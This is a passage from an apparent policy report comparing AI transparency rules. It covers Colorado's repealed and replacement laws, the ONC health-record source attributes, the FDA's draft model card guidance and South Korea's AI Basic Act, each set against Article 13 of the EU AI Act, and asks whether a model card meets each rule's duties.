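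A separate paragraph required developers, "to the extent feasible", to give deployers the information they needed for their mandatory impact assessments, through documents such as model cards and dataset cards. A developer that supplied a model card still had to provide everything else on the list, including instructions for the person monitoring the system.

The law did not require developers to use any particular explanation method. But a bank that refused a loan would have had to give the applicant the principal reasons and explain how the system contributed to the decision. A vendor whose model had 300 inputs would probably have had to help the bank do this.

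Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, before any of this applied. The start date had already moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general had confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer.

### What Colorado will require from January 2027

The replacement, SB 26-189, covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law was still on course for that date on 20 November, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) noted that California's privacy rules on automated decisions start the same day.

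Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and appropriate use, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Colorado's new AI law. The vendor's model card already covers the first three. It would need more on appropriate use, such as what an officer should do with a score of 0.15.

The old law named model cards mainly to help deployers complete impact assessments. The new law no longer requires those assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law also drops the general duty of reasonable care and the requirement to run a risk management programme.

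Colorado kept the duty to explain decisions. If a tool contributes to an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The deployer must also tell the person how to request more information or a meaningful human review. Article 86 of the AI Act sets no deadline for an explanation and contains no right to a review. For credit, the Colorado duty adds to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons.

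The developer's documents could also affect who pays for discrimination. As 葉 describes the law, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, but a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. Developers therefore have an incentive to define the intended use narrowly. If the documents mention only consumer loans of up to $20,000 and the bank uses the tool to score a larger one, the bank may have to pay the whole cost.

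How much detail the documents need is still uncertain. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. He published a draft in August. In late October, business groups asked him to revisit it, partly because they would have little time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. Until 2030, companies that break the law will have 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated.

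Many hospitals and medical devices will fall outside Colorado's new AI law, so the federal documents matter more for them. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists exceptions for organisations covered by the federal health privacy law and for devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Source attributes in health records

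The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had it, according to ONC (2025).

Since January 2025, developers of certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, have had to give users 31 facts about the tool. ONC calls them source attributes. The regulation groups them under nine headings:

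| Heading | Number | Examples | In the original model card template? | Closest item in Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's contact details, who funded the tool, what it predicts | Yes, except funding | (a), (b)(vii) |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users, and whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision | Mostly | (b)(i) |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Unsuitable settings, known risks | Yes | (b)(iii) |
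| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, whether race or sex is an input | Mostly | (b)(vi) |
| Fairness process | 2 | Steps to reduce bias | Yes | None |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, and where | No separate section | (b)(ii) |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data | Yes, but without this division | (b)(ii), (b)(v) |
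| Monitoring | 4 | How often the developer checks the tool, and results on local data | No | (e) |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems | No | (c), (e) |

Officials and lawyers often call this list of source attributes a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. The list is stricter than the original model card template, in which developers can adapt or omit sections, and it requires more information about testing. Epic's sepsis model did much worse at a Michigan hospital than in Epic's own figures. A card based on the original template could report only Epic's figures and look complete, whereas the source attributes have separate entries for results on outside data and on the hospital's own patients.

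If a developer lacks some of these results, the regulation requires it to state that they are unavailable, so a hospital can see that nobody has tested the tool elsewhere. Article 13 has no such requirement for its conditional items, which a provider can omit without comment.

The list still covers daily use much less fully than Article 13 does. A developer has to state whether a tool informs or replaces a clinician's decision and whether it uses characteristics such as race. The developer doesn't have to say who should review the output, how to override it, which unit a blood test should be in, or what happens when a result is missing. A hospital could therefore receive all 31 attributes for a sepsis tool and still not know whether the tool treats a missing lactate result as normal. The list also includes nothing about logs or the reasons for an individual patient's score.

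#### The proposal to remove them

In December 2025 ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's AI deregulation policy.

The final rule was mostly more cautious than the proposal. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. But it still removed the source attributes and the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the attributes cost.

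The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, the attributes remain part of the certification requirements, but a hospital that buys software after that date will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recommends asking for them at purchase and with every update. It adds that the FDA does not review many of the tools in health records, which leaves the federal rule against discrimination as the main remaining protection.

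### The FDA's example model card

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI that counts as a medical device, titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. One appendix contains an example model card, and another shows how to include a card in a 510(k) summary, the public document in which a manufacturer summarises why its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Patients, competitors and hospitals could then read the card.

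The card is an optional format for some of the information that comes with a device. The draft separately recommends that the labelling, which includes the instructions, describe the model's inputs, how users should prepare them, what the output means, how automated the device is, and its limitations. For a tool that reads chest X-rays, the labelling might specify the type of image and tell radiologists to examine every scan themselves.

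This is closer to Article 13 than the source attributes are, because it covers preparing the data as well as describing the model. It also has an appendix on evaluating usability. A manufacturer that followed it might discover that radiologists misread a warning, which checking the card's contents would not reveal.

But manufacturers don't have to follow the draft. It is marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain only non-binding recommendations. It was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*), and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it since. Binding rules on device labelling apply regardless, so a manufacturer could not replace its instructions with a model card.

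### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, and its implementing decree have applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's strictest everyday duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for screening loan applications, so the credit scorer could qualify.

Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* lists five specific duties for companies that offer high-impact AI, to which a national committee can add others:

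- manage the system's risks;
- make and carry out a plan to explain the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline;
- protect users;
- have people manage and supervise the system;
- keep documents showing what the company did to make the system safe and reliable.

Companies must also make an effort to assess the effect on human rights before they use high-impact AI in a product or service.

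A model card could provide the outline of the training data and serve as one of the documents the company keeps. It would not explain a result or put anyone in charge of supervision, so it could not meet the duties on its own.

#### How far the duty to explain goes

The Korean Act mentions explaining results more directly than Article 13 does. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises the duty as providing a "meaningful explanation". Chambers says the company must establish and carry out a plan, which is closer to the Korean wording. The difference could matter to a refused applicant, because a duty to have a plan does not clearly give that person a right to an explanation within a set time.

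The Act itself, rather than the decree, requires the company to explain only "within technically feasible limits". Even if nobody can say exactly why a vendor's neural network gave an applicant a score of 0.50, the vendor could easily rerun the model without the missed payment and report that the score falls to 0.10. The condition is therefore better read as excusing an incomplete explanation than as excusing the lack of one. This makes the Korean duty similar to the European Parliament's rejected proposal to require the use of all available technical means.

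The draft decree that the science ministry announced in November 2025 required companies to publish their main measures on risk, explanation, user protection, supervision and documentation, but let them withhold trade secrets, Asia Business Daily reported. Under that draft, the vendor could publish the two criteria its scorer uses and keep the formula secret. A company unsure whether its system was high-impact could ask the government, which would answer within 30 days. The EU generally leaves that classification to the provider.

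#### What the vendor must give the bank

The Korean duties are less clear about what one company must provide to another. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* observes that the Act gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain have which duties. An "AI business operator" is any entity in a business related to the AI industry, so both a vendor and a bank might qualify. None of the five duties expressly requires the vendor to give the bank instructions for use or to define a missed payment. The bank could have to supervise the scorer without any right to the vendor's error rates.

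The ministry's guidelines interpret the law and fill in some details, but they do not bind companies. The pressure to comply is also weak for now, because the ministry planned a grace period of at least one year, until January 2027 or later.

### The answers compared

Article 13 is in the last row for comparison:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Is a model card enough? | Must someone explain outputs? | Must users receive oversight and input-data instructions? |
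|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law | Repealed before it took effect | No, although the law named cards as one format | Yes, the deployer, for adverse decisions | Oversight: yes. Input data: not expressly. |
| Colorado's replacement | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Only if it also explains appropriate use | Yes, the deployer, within 30 days of an adverse decision | Instructions for appropriate use, but the required detail is unclear |
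| US source attributes | Required until 28 December 2026 | Yes, if it contains all 31 attributes | No | Oversight: only the tool's intended role. Input data: only limited facts. |
| FDA draft guidance | Non-binding draft | No, it is an optional part of the information | Only what they mean, as a recommendation | Recommended, especially for input data |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with a planned grace period | No | Yes, under a plan and as far as technically feasible | The company must arrange supervision, but has no express duty to supply either |
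| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Applies to listed uses from 2 December 2027 | No | Disputed | Oversight: yes. Input data: "when appropriate". |

A model card is enough under only one of the binding rules, the US rule on source attributes. That regulation specifies what the card must contain, so a developer can't comply with just any card it already has. Colorado's replacement law might also accept a model card, but only with instructions added.

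Laws that require explanations of decisions mostly put the duty on the company that deals with the affected person. That company may need the vendor's help, but neither Colorado's replacement law, as reported, nor the Korean Act clearly specifies how much help the vendor must give. A bank operating in Denver or Seoul should therefore negotiate for the same help as a bank in the EU, such as input definitions and a way to rerun scores with one input changed.

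### Whether anyone reads the documents

ONC dropped the source attributes partly because clinicians rarely opened them during care, according to Nonalgorithmic. This is a serious objection, since a warning can't change a decision if nobody reads it. But use by bedside clinicians may be the wrong measure. When ONC introduced the requirement in 2023, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", which need not include every doctor.

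A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A committee might read the attributes once before purchase and again after an update. Those two readings could prevent thousands of bad alerts but would add little to the number of page views.

No published study appears to examine how often hospital committees consult the attributes or whether doing so helps them choose better tools. The low use by clinicians is therefore good evidence against relying on a card to guide individual decisions, but weak evidence that hospitals don't need one. The same probably applies to the bank's loan officers and its risk department.

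Records of how people use a system can reveal problems that neither group would find in a model card. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of those the AI had not.

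The vendors in the pilot earn part of their pay from savings on denied treatment. Nonalgorithmic suggests that the source attributes existed to reveal such facts, but the relevant attribute covers only who funded the tool's development. Even a complete list of source attributes might therefore have left out the vendor's financial interest in refusals. A hospital or bank would have to look for that in the contract.
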